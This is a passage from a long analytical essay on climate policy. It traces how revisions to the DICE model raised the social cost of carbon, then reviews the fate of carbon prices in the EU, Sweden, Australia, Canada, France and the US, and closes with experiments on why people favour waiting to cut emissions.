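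The comparison uses the social cost of carbon, which is the value of the harm done by one more ton of CO2. Nordhaus calculates it for a world without climate policy, so it differs from the tax that DICE recommends, though the two are usually close. The estimate for 2015 rose almost sevenfold, from $4.54 per ton of CO2 in the 1992 edition of DICE to $30.98 in the 2016 edition, both in 2010 dollars. The estimate for 2100 rose more than twentyfold, from about $12 to about $266.

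Nordhaus converted the 1989 prices to 2010 dollars by doubling them, to allow for inflation and for changes in how economists compare incomes between countries. Adjusting for American inflation alone would have raised them by 57 percent, which would put the old estimate nearer $3.60 and make the revision a little larger.

He then changed the old model into the new one step by step and recorded how much each step changed the 2015 figure. The largest increases came from revisions to the carbon cycle, which determines how long CO2 stays in the air (66 percent), the damage estimate (59 percent), the weight given to future consumption (47 percent) and the starting size of the economy (36 percent). Faster productivity growth added 15 percent, and lower emissions per dollar of output lowered the figure by 9 percent. The changes compound, so all of them together, including those not listed here,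 multiply the figure by about 6.8.

New evidence on warming and its harm accounts for a factor of about 2.9 in the revision. The changes to the carbon cycle and the climate model together multiply the estimate by about 1.8, and the change in damage multiplies it by about 1.6. Everything else, mainly the economy and the weight on the future, accounts for a further factor of 2.3. The weight on the future is partly a value judgement, and a government could have chosen a different one in 1992 without waiting for research.

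Nordhaus regarded revisions of this size as normal. The change in the 2015 figure was about 0.9 times the standard deviation that his later work gave for such estimates, and he told readers to expect more large revisions. He described the early damage estimate as "cobbled together based on very rudimentary primary information." His physical forecasts were much more accurate. The 1992 model projected a CO2 concentration of 399 parts per million for 2015, and the actual figure was about 400.

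Nearly all of the sizeable steps in Nordhaus's list raised the social cost of carbon, which is harder to excuse than the size of the changes. Someone with unbiased estimates should expect to revise them down about as often as up, because any predictable increase should already be included. This is a single model and a handful of steps, so it might be bad luck. The early models might also have had several biases that lowered their estimates. Nordhaus himself found that they were strongly biased towards economic stagnation, and slower growth makes future damage look smaller in dollars.

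### New inputs, and a model that starts high

Even in the 2016 edition of DICE, the best path started gradually, allowed 3.5°C of warming by 2100 and ended carbon emissions only after 2100. UNEP expects current policies to lead to 2.8°C, which is less warming than under the policy Nordhaus recommended. Anyone who accepts that edition of DICE could therefore say that the world has already done enough.

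Hänsel and his co-authors, including Christian Azar, who had taken part in the 1990s dispute over timing, kept DICE's structure but changed its inputs. They first corrected two problems with the physics. The model's simplified carbon cycle was tuned to very large total emissions, so it overestimated how much each ton would raise the CO2 concentration in a world that cut early. Its temperature equations also differed from those of the leading climate models. Correcting both lowered the optimal warming for 2100 from 3.5°C to just under 3°C, with climate sensitivity left at Nordhaus's value of 3.1°C.

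Using Howard and Sterner's damage estimate of 6.7 percent lowered the figure to 2.2°C. The remaining large input was the discount rate, which converts future harm into today's money. In DICE it equals the rate at which people discount the future simply for being in the future, plus the growth rate times a number for how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Nordhaus used 1.5 percent for the first rate and 1.45 for the multiplier. The median answers in a survey of 173 experts were 0.5 percent and 1. If the economy grows at 2 percent a year, the discount rates are 4.4 and 2.5 percent. Harm worth $100 a century from now counts for about $1.35 today at Nordhaus's rate and about $8.50 at the experts' rate.

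Hänsel and colleagues ran the model once for each expert's pair of answers, and the median result was 2.0°C of warming by 2100. When they also assumed faster cuts in gases other than CO2, the median fell to 1.8°C, and Nordhaus's own discounting gave 2.0°C. With all their updates, the best path was consistent with the 2°C target for about three-quarters of the experts' views, and with 1.5°C for about a third.

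The result weakens the claim that cost-benefit models inherently favor gradual policy, since the same equations produced both answers. It does not show that the Paris targets are optimal. With Nordhaus's 2.1 percent damage estimate and his discounting, the optimal path still reaches almost 3°C of warming by 2100 even with the corrected physics, and the choice between damage estimates remains in dispute. Some of the recommended paths also depend on removing large quantities of CO2 from the air after mid-century. This version of DICE leaves out uncertainty and learning, so its results, like Nordhaus's 1991 estimate, describe the best plan when the future is known in advance.

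*Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2023) treats a ton of CO2 the way financial economists treat an investment, except that it produces losses. The model has six decision points between 2020 and 2250. Between them, the world branches into states more or less vulnerable to climate damage, so a decision-maker in 2030 faces many possible futures and one in 2150 faces only two. This act-then-learn structure, with several rounds of learning, makes the model closer to the 1990s hedging studies than DICE is.

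The model also separates dislike of risk from dislike of inequality between generations. DICE ties the two together, so someone who cares strongly about risk must also care strongly that future people will be richer, which is a reason to spend less on them. Separating them allows a decision-maker to be very averse to a disaster without discounting the future more heavily.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this raises the early price. Suppose cutting one ton now prevents $10 of harm in a good future and $200 in a bad one, and the bad future has a 10 percent chance. The expected saving is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200, or $29. If people in the bad future are so much poorer that a dollar is worth twice as much to them, the saving rises to 9 + 40, or $49. The extra $20 is an insurance premium. The price can fall later because people learn which future has arrived, which leaves less to insure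 against, and because technology makes cuts cheaper.

Bauer and colleagues found this pattern across their main versions of the model, with a carbon price that starts high and declines over time. Warming was limited to about 1.5°C by 2100 in their preferred version, and to below 2°C in one with pessimistic assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions. Letting technology improve through use lowered the cost further. The optimal price in the 2016 edition of DICE, by contrast, starts at about $40 and rises.

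A model that includes uncertainty and later learning can produce a high starting price. The 1990s result that a hedge begins near the base case came partly from the logic of waiting to learn, but also from giving the bad case a one in 400 chance and treating its costs as ordinary costs. Bauer and colleagues also make strong assumptions. They give equal weight to three conflicting damage estimates, one of which lets warming slow economic growth, and they found that the risk of slower growth had an outsized influence on the path of prices. In their sensitivity tests, the near-term price depended mostly on the discount rate. Theirs is a working paper, and its early price is only as reliable as those choices.

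### Updating, or a start date that kept moving

Most of the change in DICE looks like honest updating. Nordhaus identified the cause of each revision, published a comparison unflattering to his own earlier work, and raised his recommended carbon price as estimates of harm rose. A hedge relies on this kind of learning. But the updating was slow, and it was incomplete by the standards of Hänsel and colleagues, whose changes to the model drew mainly on studies that other researchers had already published.

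But the way each edition presents its advice makes a missed step hard to see. Every edition takes past emissions as given and recommends a fairly low price that rises from its own starting date. This is the right way to decide what to do next, since nobody can undo past emissions. A government that had followed the 1992 path would have been charging about $4.50 per ton in 2015, and would have had to raise the price almost sevenfold to follow the 2016 edition. That would have been an abrupt second step, like those in Manne's models after bad news. A government that had done nothing would have seen the same advice as a gentle ramp starting at about $31. The tightening that the old advice called for appears in the new edition as an ordinary first step, with no indication that the government is starting 23 years late.

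This cannot have caused much of the delay in carbon pricing, because actual prices fell short of even the lowest estimate, from the 1992 edition. In 2016 the average price on covered emissions was $10, and well under a quarter of emissions were covered, so the average across all emissions was below $2.40. The 1992 edition put the cost of a ton in 2015 at almost twice that.

In 2026, UNEP had to change the path against which it measures the emissions gap. Its previous report used a path to 1.5°C in which deep cuts began in 2020. The new report uses one in which they begin in 2025 and warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C before coming down. Countries' pledges for 2035 would have fallen 25 billion tons short of the old path, and they fall 16 billion tons short of the new one. The difference of 9 billion tons comes entirely from the change of path. UNEP kept the old path on its chart as a hatched grey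 band, with the old gap written beside it, so that readers could see the change. Nordhaus recommended something similar for economic models in 2018, asking their builders to publish regular comparisons of each new version with earlier ones.

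## Countries that started small, and what followed

World averages obscure the places where carbon pricing became established. In 2026 a European power station paid about €80 for each ton of CO2, while most American ones paid nothing. Sweden, the European Union, Australia and Canada introduced carbon prices between 1991 and 2019, and their later decisions are the best evidence of what happens to an initial policy after other politicians take office.

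### The European Union's glut of permits

The EU opened its Emissions Trading System (ETS) in 2005. The EU caps the total emissions of power stations and large factories. Firms must hold one permit for each ton they emit and can sell any permits they don't need. The system covers about 40 percent of EU emissions, according to *Q&A*, a journalist's guide to it (Dwyer, 2026).

At first each national government decided how many permits its own firms would get, and each had a reason to be generous. Firms got nearly all their permits free. The price still reached €30 a ton in early 2006, because nobody knew exactly how much the firms emitted. That April the first verified figures showed that there were more permits than emissions. The price dropped to €10 and by 2007 was below 20 cents, according to the French think tank Ifri.

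The second period, from 2008, went little better. The financial crisis cut industrial output, and firms could use cheap credits from projects abroad. Enerdata, an energy consultancy, estimates that the surplus reached 2.1 billion permits by 2013, more than a year's emissions. Permits then traded below €10, and according to *The economics of the EU ETS market stability reserve* (2016), some observers called the system a failure, although emissions stayed under the cap. In 2013, eight years after the system began, an observer could reasonably have called Europe's first step a token gesture.

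The EU then tightened in several stages. It held back 900 million permits from the 2014 to 2016 auctions. In 2019 it started the market stability reserve, a rule that moves permits out of the auctions when too many are in circulation and releases them when they are scarce. Later it began cancelling permits that the reserve held above a limit, 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. The yearly cut in the cap also grew, from 1.7 percent through 2020 to 2.2 percent from 2021 and 4.3 percent from 2024, with 4.4 percent due from 2028. These are percentages of a fixed base of about two billion tons, so at a given rate the cap falls by the same number of tons each year. At 1.7 percent, it would take 59 years to fall from the full base to zero, and at 4.4 percent about 23.

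The price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021 and passed €80, even though the surplus of permits remained. Silbye and Sørensen (2018), in *Towards a more efficient European carbon market*, had modelled the new rules and found that the surplus might last into the 2050s. Sandbag (2026), a Brussels think tank, calculated that unused permits at the start of 2026, including those in the reserve, still equalled 1.7 times a year's emissions. Firms can keep permits for later, so the price today depends on how scarce they expect permits to be in the 2030s. Helm and colleagues had worried that firms would not believe in a future carbon price, but after 2017 enough firms in Europe did to push the price up.

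On 17 July 2026 permits traded at €79.11 a ton, according to S&P Global. The system covers 40 percent of EU emissions, so this is equivalent to about €32 a ton spread over all of them. That is between the good-news and bad-news prices of the 1996 models, so the EU comes closer than the world does to what a hedger would have wanted after 2020. But little of the tightening was a response to news about the climate. The EU changed the rules because it had issued too many permits and its leaders had agreed on deeper targets.

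It is now loosening some of them. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) proposes yearly cuts of 3.7 percent for 2031 to 2035 and 1.7 percent, the pre-2020 rate, for 2036 to 2040. It would also halve the rate at which the reserve absorbs permits and let industries covered by the EU's carbon charge on imports keep some free permits until 2038 instead of 2034. The Commission argues that the present rate would take the cap to zero around 2040, faster than EU climate law requires. The slower cuts would allow about 1.4 billion more tons of emissions by 2040 than continuing at 4.4 percent, which is more than a year of the system's current emissions. Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, gives the same figure, and the campaign group WWF says two billion.

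On 20 October, EU governments and the Parliament also agreed to cancel fewer surplus permits by raising the cancellation threshold from 400 million to 700 million. The Commission had wanted to suspend cancellation indefinitely (Kefeli, 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*).

At the end of November the larger reform was still undecided. The Parliament's industry committee had failed to agree on a position, and environment ministers were to discuss the reform on 11 December, according to the Czech newsletter Dekarbo update's *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje*. The most disputed part may be a second carbon market, for road fuel and home heating, due in 2028. Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia oppose it because many of their poorer households still burn coal, as the Ukrainian news site Європейська правда's *У ЄС планують у грудні досягти згоди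 щодо викидів вуглецю* (2026) explains. Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026) reports that eight other governments warned against more delay. Even if this second market starts on time, the EU will release extra permits once the price passes €45 in 2020 prices.

### Sweden's tax

Sweden's carbon tax is the usual example of one that began modestly and rose. Parliament introduced it in 1991 at 250 kronor per ton of CO2, and by 2025 the rate was just over 1,500 kronor, more than three times the original rate after adjusting for inflation. Most of the rise came between 2000 and 2004, when the government raised energy taxes and cut taxes on work.

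The opening rate was high by the models' standards, however. At the exchange rate of the time, 250 kronor per ton of CO2 was about $40, or $150 per ton of carbon, some 15 times the top of the range that most of Manne's models gave for 2000. But the government halved an older energy tax in the same reform, so fuel prices rose by much less than the new tax alone would suggest. From 1993 manufacturers paid only a quarter of the full rate, and industry outside the EU's permit system did not pay the full rate until 2018.

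So Sweden started small only for industry, whose tax rate took 25 years to catch up with the full rate. The tax did have an effect in transport, where it applied in full. In *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (2019), the economist Julius Andersson compared Sweden's transport emissions with those of a weighted mix of similar countries. He estimated that the carbon tax and the extension of value-added tax to fuel together lowered them by almost 11 percent in an average year.

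Successive Swedish governments of both left and right kept the carbon tax, but that hasn't protected other climate policies. In 2024 the governing coalition sharply cut the share of biofuel that fuel suppliers must blend into petrol and diesel.

### Two repeals and a freeze

In 2009, before Australia had a carbon price, the Senate rejected a Labor government's permit scheme. The conservative opposition had just replaced a leader who supported the scheme with Tony Abbott, who didn't. The Greens, whose votes would have been enough to pass it, also voted against it because they thought it too weak.

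Before the 2010 election, Australia's Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised not to introduce a carbon tax. After the election she needed the Greens' support to govern, and in July 2012 her government began charging large emitters A$23 a ton, more than twice the European price at the time. The charge rose to A$24.15 the next year and was to become a market price in 2015. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, campaigned to "axe the tax" and won the 2013 election, and his government repealed the law in July 2014. His former chief of staff, Peta Credlin, later said on television that the scheme had not really been a carbon tax and that Abbott's side had turned it into a fight about household budgets.

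Abbott's coalition repealed the carbon price but set emission limits for the largest industrial sites. These took effect in 2016, though most were so loose that few sites had to do anything. In 2023 a new Labor government, this time with the Greens' support, used the same law to lower the limits by 4.9 percent a year until 2030. Sites that exceed their limits have to buy credits, so Australia in 2026 again has a carbon price, which covers a little over a quarter of its emissions and which voters hardly notice.

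Canada's federal government began charging C$20 a ton of carbon dioxide on fuels in 2019, in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. The charge rose on a schedule published in advance, to C$50 by 2022 and C$80 in 2024, and was to reach C$170 in 2030. About 90 percent of the money went back to households in regular payments, and the parliamentary budget office found that most families received more than they paid directly.

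Few Canadians seem to have believed this. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), a study by Matto Mildenberger and colleagues, surveyed Canadians and found that many underestimated their rebate or did not know they received one. Telling people the true amount did not make them more favourable to carbon pricing. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, took up Abbott's slogan. In 2023 the government exempted heating oil for three years, which mostly helped the Atlantic provinces and led the others to ask for exemptions too. On his first day in office in March 2025, the Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, set the fuel charge to zero from 1 April. He did not need a vote in Parliament, because the law let the cabinet set the rate.

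Canada kept its separate price on large industrial emitters. The federal rate was C$95 in 2025, with C$110 scheduled for 2026, but credits in some provincial markets traded far below the official rate. In November 2025 the federal government and Alberta, the main oil province, agreed to work towards an effective price of C$130.

France shows a third outcome. Its carbon tax rose from €7 a ton in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018 and was scheduled to reach €86 by 2022. After the "yellow vest" protests against fuel prices, which began in November 2018, the government cancelled the next increase and kept the rate at €44.60.

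| Place | Opening price per ton of CO2 | Highest price or rate | Who or what changed it | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU permits | Up to €30 in 2006, then near zero | Over €80 | Permit reserve and faster cap cuts | About €79 in July 2026, with looser rules proposed |
| Sweden | 250 kronor (1991) | Just over 1,500 kronor | Parliament, through tax reforms | Still in force |
| France | €7 (2014) | €44.60 | Government, after protests | Frozen since 2018 |
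| Australia | A$23 (2012) | A$24.15 | New parliamentary majority | Repealed in 2014, falling limits for large sites since 2023 |
| Canada, fuel charge | C$20 (2019) | C$80 | Cabinet order | Zero since April 2025, industrial price kept |

### The United States without a federal price

After President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, members of Congress tried several times to create a national market in emissions permits. A bill by John McCain and Joseph Lieberman lost in the Senate by 43 votes to 55 in 2003, and a revised version lost by 38 to 60 in 2005. Another bill, in 2008, did not get the 60 votes it needed to proceed. The Waxman-Markey bill came closest. It passed the House by 219 to 212 in June 2009 and would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. Democratic leaders gave up on a Senate version the following summer without a vote.

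By 2022 American emissions were about 17 percent below the 2005 level anyway, largely because gas, wind and solar power replaced coal. The target in the failed bill was therefore modest, but without the bill the country had no national cap that a later Congress could lower.

In 2022 Congress tried a different kind of first step with the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered tax credits for clean power, electric cars, batteries and factories and was officially estimated to cost about $370 billion over ten years. It had one narrow charge, on methane from large oil and gas operations. Its supporters hoped that new factories in Republican districts would protect it, and 21 House Republicans did ask their leaders in March 2025 to preserve the credits. But in July all but two House Republicans voted for a budget law that ended the credits for electric cars within months and closed those for new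 wind and solar projects over the next few years. The law also postponed the methane charge to 2034.

The United States formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. In February, the Environmental Protection Agency also withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars and power stations.

Some states took the step that Congress refused. California has run a permit market since 2013 and has extended it to 2045, and about ten north-eastern states have capped power station emissions since 2009. In 2024, 62 percent of voters in Washington State rejected a proposal to repeal the state's carbon market. In 2016 and 2018, before the market existed, the state's voters had rejected proposals to introduce a carbon price.

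### Pledges every five years

The Paris Agreement applies the idea of starting small to the whole world. Under the treaty, countries set their own pledges every five years, but each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last. Two years before each round, governments take stock of collective progress. The agreement therefore has all three parts of a hedge, but no country faces a penalty for a weak or missed pledge.

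The round of pledges due in 2025 was the first to follow a stocktake. Only about a dozen of nearly 200 parties met the February deadline, and most of the large emitters submitted later that year. China promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. The EU offered a range, 66 to 72.5 percent below 1990 levels, because its members could not agree on one number. Even if countries carried out every pledge, world emissions in 2035 would be far above UNEP's path to 1.5°C. The pledges did go further than earlier ones, as the treaty calls for, but the treaty does not specify by how much they should.

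Governments added little at COP31, the November 2026 summit in Antalya. They argued over whether to repeat their 2023 commitment to transition away from fossil fuels, the main result of the first stocktake. The last draft of the proposed "Antalya pact" acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out and says many developing countries would have accepted the text.

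Governments agreed on 36 agenda items, according to the conference presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. These did not include the items most relevant to tightening. Talks on the programme for faster emission cuts ended without a decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Governments also failed to agree on guidance for what future pledges should contain, so the item passed automatically to the next summit. About 80 countries signed a voluntary target for electricity to supply 35 percent of final energy use by 2035.

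Because climate summits decide by consensus, a few governments can block any rule that would make the next round of pledges stricter. The EU can change its carbon market by a large majority, so Poland had to apply the 2023 reform even though it voted against it.

### Whether weak policy builds support for stronger policy

Political scientists and economists have argued that a weak start can be a good political strategy. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner recommended that governments support clean technology first and introduce carbon pricing later. Subsidies lower the cost of the technology and create firms and workers who gain from stricter policy. Starting with a carbon price creates organised groups that lose from the policy before there are any that gain from it.

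Michael Pahle and colleagues generalized this in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018). They asked which obstacles keep policy weak at a given time, such as high costs, powerful losers, poor institutions or the fear that other countries will not follow. By their standard, an early policy helps only if it removes one of these obstacles. A government's sincere intention to tighten later is not enough. Their main examples were Germany and California, where support for renewable energy came before the more demanding policies.

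The EU's permit market fits the advice to start small and tighten later in one respect, because starting produced data that waiting would not have supplied. Before 2005, European governments did not know how much their factories emitted, and the first trading period forced firms to measure it. Those measurements caused the price collapse of 2006, and later reforms relied on them.

Manuel Linsenmeier, Adil Mohommad and Gregor Schwerhoff tested the theory more broadly in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (2022), using the order in which the G20 economies adopted climate policies. Countries that introduced a carbon price had generally adopted many other climate policies first. The theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if voters in some countries cared more about the climate and therefore got more policies of every kind, the hardest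 ones last. A statistical analysis of twenty economies can adjust for income or coal use, but has trouble separating these two explanations.

The American subsidies of 2022 are evidence against the theory. They followed its advice closely, with benefits first and no broad carbon price, but Congress cut them back within three years. Perhaps the new industries needed more time to gain the political strength that they gained in Germany. But the theory is hard to test if every repeal can be explained by saying the policy was too young, so its defenders would need to specify in advance how much time a policy needs.

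A weak early policy can also build support for keeping it weak. European industry received free permits to ease it into the system. Two decades later, firms still get 43 percent of all permits free and have persuaded the Commission to extend the practice. Greg Van Elsen of the campaign group CAN Europe, whom Dwyer quotes, objects that the permits "were never meant to become a permanent subsidy."

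### Other reasons for delay

If governments put off tightening for reasons unrelated to starting small, advice to start bigger would not have helped. Most economists attribute the delay to free riding. A country bears the whole cost of its own cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it prefers to let others act. Building on this explanation, Nordhaus proposed in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that countries with a carbon price charge a tariff on imports from those without one.

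Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), found little evidence that free riding drives countries' climate decisions. Countries adopted climate policies without waiting for others, and did not drop them when others backed out. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, no other country followed. They thought the fight between winners and losers within each country explained more. The cases here mostly support this, since elections and protests ended the Australian and Canadian charges and froze the French one. But fear of foreign competition also shaped policy design. It explains Europe's free permits and Sweden's low rate for industry, and the EU has now begun charging for the carbon in some imports, much as Nordhaus suggested.

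Organised opposition can block a carbon price before it begins or weaken it afterwards. The oil industry, for example, helped defeat the American energy tax of 1993. Opposition seems less able to end a price on industry once it exists. European steel and chemical firms have complained about the EU's emissions trading system for twenty years and won concessions. In 2026 Italy asked the EU to suspend the system, without success.

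Visible costs to voters explain the repeals better. Canada dropped the charge that drivers saw at the pump and kept the one on factories. Australia repealed a carbon price that the opposition had linked to electricity bills, then introduced a narrower one that was not as easy to link to household bills. The EU's industrial carbon market has lasted two decades, while its market for petrol and heating has been delayed by a year and includes a mechanism to hold the price down. Sweden is the exception, because households there paid the full rate from the start while industry paid a fraction. But the same reforms also cut taxes, and Swedes had high trust in government. Five cases are too few to tell which of these mattered.

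### How much a few cases can show

Starting small does not always end in postponement, since the EU went from worthless emissions permits to one of the highest carbon prices in the world. But a carbon price does not reliably survive once it is in place.

It is hard to tell from these countries how much the size of the first step matters. Sweden's high initial rate lasted, but Australia's moderately high one was repealed. Canada began low and published a schedule of increases, much as the Pew workshop had recommended in 2001, but the schedule gave opponents a future price of C$170 a tonne to campaign against. The legal form of the policy seems to matter more. One election was enough to end Australia's carbon price, and one cabinet order ended Canada's consumer charge, while an EU government that wants to abolish the ETS needs the support of a majority of the other governments and of the European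 Parliament. But this is a guess from a few examples, which writers on climate policy discuss because their outcomes were dramatic.

Webster's model lacks an estimate of the chance that a later government tightens. Making one would take a record of every carbon price ever adopted, with its opening level, its planned path and what became of it. The World Bank's list of 87 policies in force is the wrong sample because it leaves out those that were repealed. Every case here concerns a government that had already started. The 1990s advice could also have done harm where no government started, as in Washington after 1993, but testing that would mean comparing what happened with a bolder proposal that nobody made.

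## Experiments on waiting and on early targets

Experimenters can give randomly chosen people different instructions and compare what they do, whereas nobody can rerun Australia's last fifteen years with a smaller first carbon price. But most of the participants are students making decisions about a few dollars or euros.

### Misjudging how CO2 builds up

In a 2007 survey, 54 percent of American respondents wanted to wait and see or go slow on cutting emissions, as did larger majorities in Russia, China and India. Waiting makes sense for a kettle, which stops boiling soon after someone takes it off the stove. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) tested whether people think the atmosphere works the same way.

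In one experiment, 212 graduate students at MIT read a short text taken from an IPCC summary and saw a graph in which the concentration of CO2 rose to 400 parts per million and levelled off by 2100. They sketched how much CO2 land and ocean would remove each year, and then the emissions that would produce the graph. The concentration can level off only once emissions have fallen to the rate of removal. The students were told in their instructions that emissions at the time were about double that rate.

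Eighty-four percent of the students drew paths that broke this rule. Nearly two-thirds thought the concentration could settle while emissions stayed above removal, as if a bath could stop filling while the tap ran faster than the drain. Students typically drew emissions rising a little and then flattening, the same shape as the concentration curve. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

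A government that waited until climate damage was obvious would have to halve emissions at once just to keep the carbon dioxide concentration from rising that year. People who mistakenly believe that steady emissions give a steady climate would think it only had to stop emissions from growing, which makes delay look safer than it is.

Later work suggests the error is less deep-seated than it first looked. Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, set a similar task to 214 people on a free online course about sustainability. They also asked some participants directly how emissions must compare with uptake for the amount of CO2 to hold steady, and asked others the same question about a bathtub. Participants did significantly better on the direct questions. Most people seem to know how a bath fills but don't think of it when they look at an emissions graph. Talking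 it over also helps. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, found that groups did better on the task than individuals. Cabinets and committees decide in groups, so the 84 percent may exaggerate how often governments make this mistake.

It is also unclear how much the error matters for policy. Sterner and colleagues noted that earlier climate studies had not explicitly tested whether people who fail the task are more likely to want weaker policy. They asked their own participants a policy question, but those participants had volunteered for a course on sustainability, which makes them a poor sample for measuring the appeal of delay.

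### Reading about a risk and sampling it

In *Why Do We Want to Delay Actions on Climate Change?*, Dutt and Gonzalez (2010) gave 101 students at Carnegie Mellon University four problems. In each, a student could pay a carbon tax of $1,400 now, or wait and risk a much larger tax later. Fifty-one students read a description of the odds, the amounts and the dates. The other 50 saw two blank buttons. Before making a final choice, they could click each button as often as they liked to see what it cost, with a delay of one second for each year of waiting.

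| Later tax | Chance of having to pay it | Average bill for waiting | Waited after reading | Waited after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 in 10 years | 5% | $900 | 55% | 74% |
| $340,000 in 100 years | 5% | $17,000 | 44% | 74% |
| $18,000 in 10 years | 95% | $17,100 | 16% | 30% |
| $340,000 in 100 years | 95% | $323,000 | 12% | 10% |

Across all four problems, participants chose to wait 47 percent of the time after sampling and 33 percent after reading. The difference is statistically significant but small (effect size *r* = 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Among those who sampled, the chance of the large tax mattered far more, with 74 percent waiting when it was low and 20 percent when it was high, an effect size of 0.54. The date made no significant difference in either group.

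Sampling encouraged waiting because people sampled so little. They typically clicked each button once or twice, and the risk of the large tax was only 5 percent, so 45 of the 50 participants never saw it in the ten-year problem and 43 never saw it in the hundred-year one. About four in five of these chose to wait, compared with only four of the 12 cases where someone had seen it. A government that delays tightening until it has seen harm is in a similar position, since a run of mild years is reassuring but is poor evidence about a rare disaster.

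But waiting was not always a mistake. In the first problem it cost less on average, $900 against $1,400. In the second, the average bill of $17,000 comes due in a century, and at the discount rate implied by Nordhaus's assumptions it is worth about $230 today. Waiting also cost participants less real money on average. They started with $7, and the $1,400 tax took 31 cents of it, while the larger taxes took 43 and 55 cents. Someone who waited on a 5 percent risk therefore lost two or three cents on average, although participants knew only that they might lose up to $2. The experiment is better evidence of what makes waiting attractive than of how many people wait when they shouldn't.

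Dutt and Gonzalez, in *Climate Risk Communication*, then let 87 people earn interest by waiting. Each had $5 in a bank account paying 2 percent interest, and could pay a $6 tax now or wait 10 or 60 years and risk a tax of $18 or $36. Over 60 years, the $5 grew to $16.41. People who read a description of the choice waited more often when the tax was distant or small, but its timing and size made no difference to those who sampled the outcomes instead. Richels and his co-authors had argued in 1996 that money set aside for later cuts earns a return, and people seem to find that argument persuasive when they see it in writing.

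The two researchers also built a climate simulator in which the player sets emissions and absorption and sees the resulting level of CO2 as water in a tank. NAAEE's *Interactive Climate Change Simulator an Effective Learning Tool* summarises their test of it with 120 adults. Half did the drawing task on paper, and half practised on the simulator first. Those who practised made fewer of the errors that Sterman and Booth Sweeney found, and people with a technical education gained more. *Experience in a Climate Microworld* (2018) reports three further experiments, with 100, 90 and 60 participants, in which the simulator again reduced errors. Harder practice problems worked no better than easy ones.

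These experiments measured understanding, not willingness to act. The best evidence on preferences is an earlier simulator experiment, described in Dutt and Gonzalez's 2010 paper, in which people who had practised made fewer wait-and-see choices in a follow-up task. This result and the button experiment led them to call experience a double-edged sword, because people wait less when they see certain and immediate results of their decisions and more when the results are uncertain and delayed, as they are with the real climate.

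### Groups that must reach a sum together

All of these participants decided alone. In 2008, Manfred Milinski, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Society in Germany, and his colleagues published an experiment with groups of six students. Each student received €40 and decided over ten rounds how much to pay into a common account. If the group reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each student risked losing that money. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent.

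The payoffs explain much of this. Someone who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20. Someone who pays nothing, in a group that fails, keeps €4 on average at a 90 percent risk and €36 at a 10 percent risk. The result is still discouraging for hedging, which means asking people to pay something now against a danger that is probably mild.

In *Cooperative interaction of rich and poor can be catalyzed by intermediate climate targets*, Milinski, Röhl and Marotzke (2011) gave some players more money than others. They also added an intermediate target to the game, which put players' money at risk halfway through if the group missed it. With this target, rich players were willing to make up for what the poor players did not pay. Rich players in mixed groups paid clearly more than those in groups where everyone was rich, according to *Ein Ass im Klima-Poker* in the Max Planck Society's magazine, MaxPlanckForschung.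 The risk at the halfway point was only 10 percent, and Milinski told the magazine that he had expected hardly anyone to take it seriously.

An intermediate target is closer to the published schedule of increases that the Pew workshop recommended. It is not a hedge, because the players know the final sum from the start and learn nothing on the way. The result still bears on the fear that a modest early demand will lull people into paying less later, since in this experiment an early demand with a small penalty brought in more money from those who could best afford it.

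Countries that miss their Paris pledges face no such penalty. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a setup closer to Paris in an experiment published in 2016. Players set a group target, pledged contributions and then paid, with or without a review of one another's performance. Groups with a review set higher targets and pledged more, but their players contributed little or nothing more. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that an early target changes what people pay only if there is a penalty for missing it.

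### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies offered people a choice among "insure now, tighten later", "act now" and "wait". Dutt and Gonzalez offered only "act now" and "wait", and participants who waited could not act later. Milinski's players could catch up later but never received news that changed the target. The experiments date from 2007 to 2019, before much of the recent backlash against carbon prices.

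A direct test would need two decisions, because the worry about hedging concerns the second one. Researchers could ask a random sample of voters whether they support a carbon tax of $20 a ton. One group would read that the tax is insurance, to be raised if the evidence gets worse, another that it is the first stage of a fixed plan, and a third would read the case for waiting until more is known. The tax has to be the same in every version to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the price.

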